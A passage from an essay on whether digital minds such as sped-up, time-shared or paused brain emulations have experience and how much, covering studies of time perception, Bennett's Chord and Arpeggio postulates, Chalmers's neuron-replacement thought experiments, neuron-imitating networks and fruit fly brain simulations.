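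Other researchers connect frames with alpha rhythms, waves of electrical activity that repeat about ten times a second and are strongest at the back of the head. If each wave produced a frame, a minute would contain about 600 frames, but a 450-millisecond window allows only 133, so the wave and the window can't both be the unit of felt time.

In *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020) tried to change people's alpha frequency directly. They taught 18 people to recognise an interval of 600 milliseconds, then asked them whether circles on a screen lasted as long. During this task, they passed a weak alternating current through the back of each person's head, either at that person's own alpha frequency or two cycles per second above or below it. Faster stimulation made intervals seem longer. The difference between the fastest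 and slowest conditions was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from stimulation at the person's own frequency. Mioni and colleagues didn't measure brain waves after the stimulation, so they couldn't confirm that the rhythm had changed.

Later studies give little support to the idea that faster alpha rhythms make time seem longer. In *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024) ran a similar test on 24 people and added a condition with fake stimulation. Participants had to remember the length of one second from everyday life, and the study found no significant effect on how long it seemed. In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured alpha rhythms in 55 people without trying to change them.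 People with faster rhythms judged durations more precisely but did not judge them to be longer. This would be expected if a faster rhythm gives the brain finer information about time without making more time seem to pass.

Some researchers have also used discrete sampling, possibly at the alpha rate, to explain why people misjudge the positions of moving objects. Cottier, Turner and colleagues (*No Evidence That Resting-State Individual Alpha Frequency...*, 2025) tested 61 people on eight of these illusions and reported no correlation between the size of any illusion and the speed of a person's alpha rhythm. This removes one reason for thinking that alpha rhythms set the sampling rate, but it doesn't rule out discrete sampling.

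Even if there are frames, felt duration might not depend on their number. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, propose that the brain processes duration unconsciously and then attaches it, like colour, as a kind of label to what a person perceives. A single frame could then present something as having lasted a long time. All of these experiments also asked people to judge what they saw, and judged duration could change without felt duration changing.

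### How much more pain could fit into an hour

Mogensen asks why, even if the frame theory is true, dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse. Treating each frame of pain as one unit, and more units as worse, gives strange results for a mind whose experience is continuous. If its whole stretch of pain counts as one unit, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second.

More frames might make a varying pain worse by preserving its peaks. Some philosophers think that a pain's badness rises faster than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, a moment of pain at level 8 followed by one at level 2 has a total badness of 64 + 4 = 68. A mind that blurred the two together would feel level 5 twice, for a total of 50. But a steady pain has no peaks, so this can't be a general reason for counting frames.

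Mogensen's other suggestion is that people may be unconscious between frames, without noticing it. More frames per second would then leave less time without pain. Let each frame of pain last *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds. Pain fills a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. Adding frames can increase that fraction only until the gaps close and it reaches 1, so the most it can multiply the pain by is

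1 ÷ *x*/(*x* + *y*) = (*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

For example, if frames last 50 milliseconds and gaps last 400, a person in constant pain feels it only one ninth of the time. Doubling the number of frames doubles the pain, but adding frames can make it at most nine times as bad. An hour of pain could be made a thousand times worse only if frames took up no more than a thousandth of ordinary waking life.

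The gaps between percepts are speculative. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) argue in *All in Good Time* that long periods of unconscious processing come before each conscious percept, and Mogensen notes that they write as if there were gaps between percepts. But the experiments don't rule out that the mind holds each percept until the next one replaces it, as a computer screen holds an image. The bound also assumes that the pain's intensity stays the same and that each frame keeps its length when frames come more often.

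The assumption about length fails for Simone's simulations. A thousandfold speed-up would shorten a 50-millisecond frame to 50 microseconds and a 400-millisecond gap to 400 microseconds, so pain would still fill a ninth of the time. An hour of the fast life would contain no more pain than an hour of the slow one. Mogensen also points out that the gap theory doesn't make felt duration important in itself, since it counts only the clock time that pain fills. He knows of no better theory that does, but he presents this as a challenge to find one, not as proof that none can exist.

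### A whole life in one instant

If clock time determines how much pleasure or pain a life contains, a life that took no time would contain none. Pruss (2024), in *Computationalism and subjective time*, argues that such a life is possible if minds are computations. His example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either full or empty. A full cell stays full at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are full, and an empty cell becomes full if exactly three are. These rules can carry out any computation, so if computation is sufficient for a mind, some very large pattern in the game would have one.

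Pruss imagines a world in which each new grid appears beside the last rather than after it. Particles in one flat layer of space instantly cause the right pattern in the next layer, which instantly causes the next, and so on without end. All the particles vanish a moment later. The layers contain the same steps as an ordinary run of the game, each causing the next, so they could contain a whole conscious life. Childhood would come before old age in the sequence, even though the whole life would happen at once. Pruss concludes that, for a computationalist, the order of events within a mind need not depend on time outside it.

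A computationalist could insist that the steps of a mind must follow one another in time, but Pruss thinks this would be an arbitrary addition. It does seem arbitrary if the only reason for it is to avoid his example. Those who hold, as Pelczar does, that a law of nature links a system's organisation to its experience have another way to avoid the example, because our laws don't cover a world where causes act instantly across space. Those who think the right computation is enough for experience in any possible world have to accept that the instantaneous life would include experience, and it would then be odd for them to say that its joys and pains don't matter.

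### Counting steps instead of seconds

The natural alternative for a computationalist is to measure experience by the computation itself. In the discussion that Tomasik started, Pablo Stafforini argued that a program contains the same amount of pain on a fast computer as on a slow one, and that the fast computer only makes the experience denser. Tomasik agreed, writing that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. But he counted only the computation that makes a mind aware of its own emotional states, so in his view doubling the brain's unconscious systems would not double its pleasure.

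On this view, Simone's one-hour life and her decades-long life contain the same amount of experience because they have the same steps, and the upload in prison should serve its four years in its own time. The answer is less clear if a programmer finds a way to produce the same happiness in 10 steps instead of 20. If the steps themselves count, the shorter program may contain only half as much happiness, even if its owner reports feeling as happy as before. If the happiness counts as a whole, however many steps it takes, we need a way to tell which steps a programmer can remove without losing any of it.

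## A mind computed one step at a time, time-shared or paused

In a brain, billions of neurons change at the same time. A computer usually has far fewer processors than the simulated network has neurons, so each processor updates many neurons in turn. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of model time and a processor handles 1,000 neurons, it has 100 nanoseconds to update each one when the emulation runs at human speed. The emulation can go through the right states in the right order, but the physical events that produce those states follow a different schedule from the brain's. Some philosophers who would not object to speed alone think this schedule could matter to experience.

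### Four units, updated together or in turn

In a ring of four units, A, B, C and D, each unit is either on (1) or off (0). At every step, B copies A, C copies B, D copies C and A copies D. If the ring starts at 1, 1, 0, 0, four small circuits working simultaneously change it to 0, 1, 1, 0.

A single processor has to update the units one at a time, and it can't overwrite each value as it goes. If it did, it would set A to 0, B would copy the new A instead of the old one, and the ring would end at 0, 0, 0, 0. So the program keeps the old list, writes the new values into a second list, and switches to the second list once it is complete. After four turns the second list contains 0, 1, 1, 0, the same next state that the four circuits reached, so someone who saw only the completed steps couldn't tell the two machines apart.

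The two machines carry out the same computation when judged by the rule *F*, which takes one complete state to the next. They differ at a finer grain, because the single processor goes through half-finished lists that the four circuits never produce. Campero and colleagues argue that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions but can't use the same methods, and that Turing machines don't directly model parallel events. In their view, requiring parallelism for consciousness departs from the letter of computational functionalism but not from its spirit.

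### Chord and Arpeggio

Someone who sees a red square sees the colour and the shape together. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) assumes that each ingredient of such a moment corresponds to a physical condition. An experienced moment seems to last a little while, so he asks whether all the conditions must hold at one instant or whether each need only hold at some point within a short window.

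These requirements are different. Let *p*(*t*) mean that the condition for red holds at instant *t*, and *q*(*t*) that the condition for square does. If *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are both true at some instant in the window, then each is true at some instant in it. But the reverse doesn't follow, because *p* might hold only at the start of the window and *q* only at the end, just as two people can visit a museum on the same day without ever being there together. Bennett proves this for any number of ingredients.

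He also proves that if every condition, once met, holds until the end of the window, then all of them hold together once the last is met. This complicates the case of the four units, because their new values stay in the second list and are all there at the end of the pass, although one processor wrote them in turn. If the ingredients of experience are stored values, a serial computer can have them all at once. Bennett instead models a serial computer by which units are active at each instant, and at most one ever is.

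Bennett names his two postulates after ways of playing notes. Under Chord, all the physical ingredients of a moment of experience must be present at the same instant within the window. Under Arpeggio, each ingredient must occur at some point in the window, but they don't all have to occur at once. Neither postulate gives a sufficient condition for experience.

Bennett defines a machine's concurrency capacity as the largest number of contributors it can have active at once. Under Chord, a machine with a capacity below *n* cannot have an experience that needs *n* contributors together, even with a longer window or a faster clock. A strictly serial machine has a capacity of one, so under Chord it could not have any experience that needs two simultaneous contributors, even if it ran a perfect emulation that described the red square in detail. Under Arpeggio, the same emulation might still be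 conscious. Bennett points out that if the ingredients need not be synchronised, an ant colony or a human population could be conscious too.

Bennett acknowledges that the theorem is compatible with both postulates, but he prefers Chord because of evidence from neuroscience. In a 2007 experiment by Melloni and colleagues, people consciously saw some briefly presented stimuli and missed others. Local brain activity was similar in both cases, but when people saw the stimulus, fast rhythms in distant areas of cortex briefly synchronised. In 2005, Massimini and colleagues found that a magnetic pulse to the brain during non-REM sleep could produce a strong response that did not spread. In 2013, Casali and colleagues published a measure based on how widespread and varied the response to such a pulse is. It tracks the level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

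This evidence seems weaker than Bennett suggests, though he doesn't present it as proof. The studies compare brains that are doing different things, whereas Chord and Arpeggio differ over two machines doing the same thing on different schedules. A faithful emulation of someone seeing the stimulus would have synchronised rhythms in model time, and an emulation of someone missing it would not, whether the processors updated the neurons together or in turn. Computational functionalists can accept that synchrony between neurons matters, since spikes that arrive together affect other neurons differently from spikes that arrive separately, but they have no reason yet to think the hardware must be synchronised as well.

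Bennett proposes building pairs of systems that follow the same rule and give the same reports, where one updates all its parts at once and the other updates them one at a time. An engineer could then measure the shortest window in which every ingredient occurs at some point, and the shortest in which they all occur at once. For the four units updated in turn, the shortest window in which each becomes active is four turns long, and they are never all active at once. But the experiment would measure only the schedules. Since both systems would describe their experience in the same way, it couldn't show which system's description was right.

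### Sharing a processor, and stopping it

A processor running two emulations might alternate between them one step at a time, so each is paused about half the time. Present AI systems already share hardware in a similar way. Shiller (2025) observes in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many chatbot replies. Suppose that each of these computations would produce consciousness if it ran alone. Shiller argues that one could coherently hold either that the cluster contains many interwoven minds or that it contains at most one, and that it isn't clear how to decide.

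Computational functionalism seems to support counting two time-shared emulations with separate memory as two minds. Neither emulation's state affects the other's next step, so each goes through the same states as it would alone. If their experiences merged, neither could notice or mention it. Someone who thinks there is only one mind presumably has to count minds by their hardware.

Campero and colleagues quote Shiller's questions about much longer interruptions. If an engineer pauses an emulation midway through an experience and leaves it paused for 1,000 years, does the experience last the full 1,000 years, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause?

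If the engineer pauses the emulation for 1,000 years after step 50,000, step 50,001 still follows from the same state by the same rule. An emulation that was halfway through complaining of toothache finishes its sentence and has no memory of a gap. A computational functionalist has good reason to think it felt nothing during the pause, because no computation took place. The lack of memory doesn't prove this, since a pain could leave no trace. Even someone who measures pain by clock time could leave out the 1,000 years, on the grounds that there was no pain during them.

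The pause also gives defenders of Chord a reason to count activity, rather than stored values, as the ingredients of experience. A paused computer's memory can hold every value of a mental state at once for 1,000 years, and this doesn't seem to bring the experience any closer to occurring.

Shiller also asks whether experiences would come and go in a computer whose clock ticks once every 1,000 years, leaving it motionless for centuries between changes. If they would, something similar should be true of ordinary processors, whose circuits also switch, settle and wait for the next tick, perhaps a billion times a second. Their waits are shorter, but a computational functionalist can't use that to treat the two cases differently.

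A tenth of a second of toothache takes 1,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The slow computer, running one step per tick, would need a million years to produce it. A computational functionalist can reply that the toothache belongs to the whole series of steps and not to any one tick or gap, much as a game of chess by post isn't happening at any particular moment while a letter is on its way. It is hard to believe that such a machine could be in pain, but this may be partly because it is hard to imagine watching it for long enough to see it do anything.

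### Memory that keeps moving

*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes a system that works almost this slowly. Every year a publisher issues an atlas showing the state of every neuron in one brain. The editors work out each new edition from the last, using the rules for how neurons affect one another. Over the decades, the printed editions go through the same states as a living brain. Shiller thinks it plausible that the atlas is not conscious. The main reasons are that the pages don't do anything themselves and that every edition is made of new material, not that the process is slow.

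Ordinary computers are similar in both respects. Neurons act on one another directly and mostly last a lifetime, whereas a number in memory does nothing until a processor reads it and writes a new one. An operating system gives a program whatever memory is free, so the value for a particular simulated neuron can be stored in a different place from one run to the next, or move during a single run. When several processors share the work, the system may not decide which one will handle the next part until that part is ready. This flexibility is partly a way of gaining speed, because it helps keep all the processors busy.

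To show why this might matter, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen human brain, works out the state it would have reached a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from fresh atoms. The machine then repeats the process with the new brain. Shiller's intuition is that the series of brains would not be conscious, even though it goes through the same states as a conscious brain. He claims only that this is plausible even if functionalism is true.

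The thought experiment freezes the brains, has an outside machine do all the work, and uses new atoms each time, so it is hard to know which changes produce the intuition. If the only problem is that the material keeps changing, engineers could fix it fairly easily. Shiller suggests reserving particular memory cells for particular parts of a network, or building chips that store each connection's strength where the chip uses it. The program would stay the same, and its owner might notice only a change in cost or speed.

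### When the right answer has to come at the right time

The objections so far concern how a computer is organised, but one could also object that timing is sometimes part of the computation itself. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie and Klein illustrate this in *Computing in the nick of time* with the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600 games console. A television of the period used a beam to draw one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console had to set up the left half of the maze before the beam started a line, then change the settings just before it reached the right half. Working out the correct maze too late would ruin the game, as would changing the settings too early.

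Ritchie and Klein conclude that correct timing is part of the task in such cases. The same is true of a system that lands an aircraft. They contrast this with ordinary engineering preferences, since an ugly or expensive adding machine still adds correctly. Their argument fits an older complaint by Lee, in *Absolutely Positively on Time*, that the most influential models of computing barely cover concurrency and are poorly suited to software embedded in physical devices.

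If the brain is a computer with deadlines, as Ritchie and Klein suggest, a description of its steps that omits their timing leaves out part of what it computes. But Ritchie and Klein don't discuss consciousness, and missing a deadline need not end it, since a person who reacts too late to catch a ball is still conscious.

The deadlines also depend on what the computer is connected to. If the Pac-Man console, the television and the player all ran 1,000 times faster, the deadline would shrink from 63.6 microseconds to 63.6 nanoseconds and the game would work as before. The same is true of an emulation sped up together with its simulated body and surroundings. If it controls a human-sized robot instead, its commands may come too early, and on this view it may no longer be doing the same computation as the brain it came from.

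### Computations that die with their hardware

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton uses the term mortal computation for a computation that relies on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. A network might learn to use the uneven responses of its own circuits, for example, and the settings it learned would then be useless on any other chip. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

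1. If computational functionalism is true, every system that can feel pain carries out some one computation.
2. Some animals can feel pain but can't be programmed, because they can't carry out the basic instructions that programs are made of.
3. Anything that carries out a program's computation must be able to carry out the basic instructions on which the program depends.
4. So the computation for pain is not a program.

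Programmers can write a program for any Turing computation. Kleiner infers from this that pain is not a Turing computation, and therefore not an "immortal" computation, meaning one that could move between machines.

The third premise seems too strong. An engineer could build a circuit that does nothing but sort lists by merge sort. Nobody could program it, because it lacks most of the instructions of a general-purpose computer. By the same reasoning, merge sort would not be a program, but it clearly is. Kleiner could reply that the circuit and the program carry out different computations because they are built from different basic operations. But a computational functionalist could then deny that animals in pain all share a computation in such a narrow sense. In a later note, Shiller treats software as conceptually separable from hardware, even if hardware constrains software in practice.

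Kleiner also allows that an ordinary program might realise a mortal computation. If it can't, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer lacks consciousness from the start, and running it faster makes nothing worse.

### Dung and Kersten's reply

Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, object to Shiller's constraints whether they apply to all computing or only to consciousness. If they apply to all computing, then laptops don't compute, because their memory and processors violate the constraints, and a theory of computing with that result is plainly wrong. If they apply only to consciousness, they look arbitrary to anyone who accepts that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Dung and Kersten compare this to saying that wooden parts and concrete parts must meet different conditions to make up a house.

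Dung and Kersten argue that Shiller's constraints mix two sets of intuitions. The first is about what counts as computing, and supports only weak conditions, such as those that stop a rock from counting as a computer. The second is about which systems are conscious. Someone who feels sure that the series of frozen brains has no experience, even though it carries out the right computation, has a reason to doubt computational functionalism itself. They add that people may not share this intuition once they remember that the system could talk at length about its experiences.

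They think that a machine with the right organisation doesn't need the same parts to persist. They say stable parts might seem necessary because we usually explain what a machine does by pointing to parts that keep doing the same job, which would be difficult if the parts changed constantly.

This seems a good reply to the worry about memory, but it works less well against the claims about timing. Ritchie and Klein base their argument on games consoles and aircraft, not on intuitions about consciousness, and their view doesn't imply that laptops compute nothing. The reply works better against Chord. Chord could be a claim about computing, that updating four units in turn carries out a different algorithm from updating them together. But Bennett supports it by appealing to the unity of experience and to studies of conscious people, so Dung and Kersten could say that he, too, has given a reason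 to doubt that computation is enough.

### What this means for a linear speed-up

A linear speed-up doesn't change which events happen at the same time and which happen one after another. A machine therefore satisfies Chord at 1,000 times normal speed if and only if it satisfies it at normal speed.

Arpeggio gives the same result if the window shrinks along with everything else. The window does shrink this way in Bennett's formal model, where time is measured in changes rather than seconds. If the window were instead a fixed tenth of a second by an outside clock, a faster machine could fit more of the ingredients into it, while the computer with the 1,000-year tick could never fit in two successive steps. This view implies that slowing a mind down could end its experience, and perhaps that speeding one up could create experience.

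Ritchie and Klein's view allows the speed-up if whatever sets the deadlines speeds up too. Shiller's worries about memory apply equally at any clock speed, as long as the computer assigns memory in the same way. So most of these views give no reason to worry about a linear speed-up in itself. The main exception is a view that ties experience to fixed lengths of real time.

But engineers often gain speed by changing the schedule. If they double the number of processors, twice as many updates happen at once. Under Chord this can only help, and the best candidate for a conscious emulation might be a machine like BrainScaleS, which has a separate circuit for every neuron. If engineers instead replaced 1,000 processors with one that was 1,000 times faster, the updates would happen one at a time. The emulation would behave the same and run at least as fast, but if Chord is true, it could lose most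 of its experience.

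## Neurons replaced by faster artificial parts

A programmer could make an emulation run faster on the same computer by replacing the detailed simulation of each neuron, which may involve thousands of equations, with a shorter calculation that sends out the same signals. Two thought experiments by David Chalmers about replacing neurons one at a time are the best-known reason to expect experience to survive this change.

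### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, qualia. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same organisation at a fine enough grain have the same qualia, whatever they are made of. By organisation he means a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and how its next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs.

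Suppose he is wrong, and that Robot, a silicon copy of a man's brain, has no experience. Surgeons could turn the man into Robot gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones, then replace a neighbouring neuron, and continue until no neurons are left. At every stage the patient is watching a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache. Chalmers calls the patient at the halfway stage Joe, and argues roughly as follows:

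1. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the neuron it replaced, so the rest of Joe's brain does exactly what it would have done anyway.
2. Joe therefore says and judges the same things about his experience as the original man.
3. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere along the series experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades by degrees.
4. It is very implausible that replacing one neuron could extinguish a whole vivid scene.
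5. If experience fades, Joe sees pale pink and hears a distant rumble while sincerely judging that the uniforms are bright red and the crowd is loud. It is very implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong about his own experience.
6. So Robot probably has experience after all.

Chalmers's argument resembles the old puzzle about taking grains from a heap, but he doesn't assume that one replacement never makes a difference. He considers gradual fading and rejects it because Joe would be enormously mistaken about his own experience. He concludes that the laws of nature probably don't allow a faded Joe, but doesn't claim that one is logically impossible.

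### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experience, it might see blue where the man saw red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because the patients in between could have experiences as bright and varied as the man's, and would not be badly mistaken about them.

Chalmers therefore divides the replacement into ten equal stages. If the man sees red at the start and Robot sees blue at the end, at least one stage must make a difference large enough to notice. The surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage, install it beside the neurons it would replace, and add a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple should change between looking red and looking blue to the man. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals in either position, so he notices nothing, however closely he watches. Chalmers thought this even harder to believe than fading, although he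 now considers the fading argument better.

Chalmers admits that his argument leaves a loophole about speed. A working brain would not function if surgeons switched in a circuit that ran a thousand times too fast. They would first have to slow the circuit to match the brain, so the experiment would not show what happens when the whole system speeds up again. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to change the colours a system experiences when nothing else can. Still, his thought experiments cover only fast parts running at the brain's original pace. Their extra speed becomes useful only once every part is artificial and they can all run faster together, which is a linear speed-up and needs its own defence.

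### Could Joe be that wrong?

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the man was enjoying the game, so nothing in the brain could correspond to his horrified realisation. The man could have it only if beliefs can be independent of everything the brain does.

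People can be very wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses Ned Block's reply that Joe is impaired in a natural sense, because his introspection fails completely. If Chalmers insists that Joe is healthy because his brain has a healthy brain's organisation, he assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is close to what he set out to prove. This objection seems right, though Mogensen thinks someone may find a way to repair Chalmers's argument.

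Sudden disappearance also has defenders. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez suggest that the vividness of experience, *H*, might change over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. As long as *L* is above −1/4, *H* can stay at a positive value. That value is about 0.71 when *L* reaches −1/4, and if *L* falls any further, the only resting point left is zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore end a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that nothing suggests vividness follows such an equation, and that *H* would still pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down.

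Mogensen suggests that there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle still stands there, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, Joe never determinately has a faded experience, so there is never a conscious person who is badly mistaken.

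The surgeons could try to avoid this problem by replacing all the visual neurons first. Joe would then presumably hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing, without noticing the loss. To avoid this conclusion, Mogensen has to hold that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Many people reject this view, but some do so because they think activity in the visual areas can be conscious by itself. If it can, people may often have experiences they cannot report, and premise 5 looks weaker even if Mogensen's view is wrong.

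A computational functionalist can't accept Mogensen's objection as it stands, because it assumes that biological material matters. But a similar problem could arise inside a computer. If experience depends on the steps inside each neuron, replacing those steps with shortcuts, one neuron at a time, might make it gradually less clear whether the right computation is still running.

### How large the replaced part can be

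When surgeons replace one of the brain's 86 billion neurons, practically everything that produces Joe's judgements remains and receives the same signals. It is hard to believe that such a small change could end an experience, or that Joe would fail to notice if it did. Chalmers's argument is strongest for parts of this size.

Now suppose engineers replace a patch of visual cortex with a single device that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain but computes them in a completely different way. Most of Joe's reasoning, memory and speech lies outside the patch, so if the device provided no experience of colour, an otherwise healthy mind would still be wrong about what it sees. Premise 5 therefore applies as before. Premise 4 helps much less, because replacing millions of neurons at once might well remove an experience suddenly.

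In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) allows surgeons to replace whole brain areas. If someone suggests that one such step could end experience, he divides it into ten or more smaller steps and asks again. But this requires the device's parts to correspond to parts of the patch it replaces. If the device uses an entirely different method, there may be no working halfway stage, just as half of bubble sort joined to half of merge sort probably wouldn't sort anything. The case for the device then depends almost entirely on the claim that Joe would notice a loss. Anyone who thinks the visual areas can have experiences that the rest of the brain can't report has a reason to doubt that claim.

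The argument fails if the device replaces everything that produces reports about experience, including attention, introspection and the planning of speech. The device then makes the judgement "nothing has changed", and it does so whether or not it feels anything, because its engineers designed it to reach that judgement whenever the old brain would have. If experience has gone, nothing remains of the old mind that should have noticed. Chalmers similarly concedes that if all is dark inside Robot, "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong".

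He also limits the size of the circuit in the dancing argument. He thinks a tenth of the brain is safe, and perhaps a fifth or a quarter. If the circuit were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

Someone might still hope to justify replacing large parts by starting with small ones. Engineers could replace every neuron with a chip, then replace each pair of chips with one device that has the same outward behaviour, and keep merging devices in the same way. After 27 rounds of merging, each device would replace about 134 million neurons, or 0.16% of the brain. After 37 rounds, there would be one device, which might share nothing with the original brain except its behaviour. The early rounds seem safe because nearly all of the mind lies outside each device, but this is no longer true by the last few rounds, even though no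 single round stands out as the one that must go wrong.

Chalmers's thought experiments support replacing neurons, or small groups of neurons, with parts that do the same job faster. Under his definition, a grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons probably qualifies, though a coarser one might. Read alone, this definition could seem to permit very large devices that keep the same behaviour, which the thought experiments do not support.

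### Short programs that imitate one neuron

Both thought experiments assume that each new part behaves exactly like the one it replaces. Nobody has built such a part for a cortical neuron, but researchers have trained short programs to imitate a detailed simulation of one. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes the best-known attempt, which Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021.

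Researchers fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed model of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the recent input spikes alone, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. The first network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model.

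Its score for predicting spikes was 0.9911, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond that has one than in a random millisecond that doesn't. A network with a score this high can still predict many false spikes, because silent milliseconds are far more common than spikes. For a much simpler test neuron, the team chose a setting at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. At that rate, a cell that fires once a second would gain about two extra spikes a second, though some of these might be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

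Such errors matter to the replacement argument. If the new part sends different signals, the rest of the brain may behave differently, and premise 1 would then fail. Joe might notice a change, and he might also become a slightly different person.

The network needed most of its size to imitate one kind of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage around it. When the team removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of input imitated the cell about as well.

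Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell model with a far smaller program. It has a set of memories that leak away at different rates and a small network that updates them as spikes arrive. The program needed about 53,000 adjustable numbers to reach the same standard as the 2021 network, which needed about 10 million. Adding up the inputs to each stretch of the cell's branches before processing them cut the total to about 8,000. The smallest successful version had 5,329, nearly 1,900 times fewer than the 2021 network.

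These programs work very differently internally. The 2021 network keeps no memory and reprocesses the full 153 milliseconds of input each time, whereas the smaller program carries its memory forward. If either matched the cell exactly, Chalmers's argument would support using it, because the other neurons would receive the same signals from it as from the cell.

Later work has extended the method. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a network that reproduces how NMDA receptors respond to inputs arriving close together. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports experiments with whole networks of leaky-memory neurons, in which the researchers could vary each neuron's complexity separately from the wiring. Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat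 ones. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested made worse predictions for a human cell model than for a rat one.

The training target in Beniaguev's and Spieler's studies was a simulated neuron, so a perfect score would only show that the short program matched the long one. The scores also measure only voltages and spikes, and an experiment on one simulated cell can't show whether an emulation made of such programs would feel anything.

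### Fruit fly brains built from a wiring diagram

Models of whole brains simplify neurons much further. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using a map of its roughly 50 million synapses and a prediction of which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks back towards −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches −45. The team took most of the settings from earlier research and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

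When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis, also became active. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths. The team also compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were consistent.

Some of those predictions were easy to get right. In one test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was right for 95% of the types, but answering "no" for every type would have been right for 87%. Excluding this test, the model's overall accuracy was 84%.

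The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, direct electrical connections, neurons that don't spike, long-range chemical signals and internal states. Its neurons also don't fire until something activates them, so inhibiting one that isn't firing has no effect. The team thinks this may be why the model didn't reproduce the role of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to help feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron.

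Later models have given the fly a body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Eon Systems in which 139,255 simulated neurons made a virtual fly walk and groom itself. The fly couldn't form memories because the model's synapses don't change in strength. 许's Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026) describes a fly with a more detailed body. Researchers connected its motor neurons to 96 leg muscles and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other receptors. When they prompted this fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies.

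Simulations like these no longer need a supercomputer. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account, describes a home computer simulating 166,700 neurons with Shiu and colleagues' settings. The simulation takes visual input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. It runs at 0.23 times real time on the computer's main processor and 1.46 times real time on its graphics chip.

Realistic movement is poor evidence that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly, although no such animal could exist. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar problems in many popular demonstrations, most of which did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He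 also says that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

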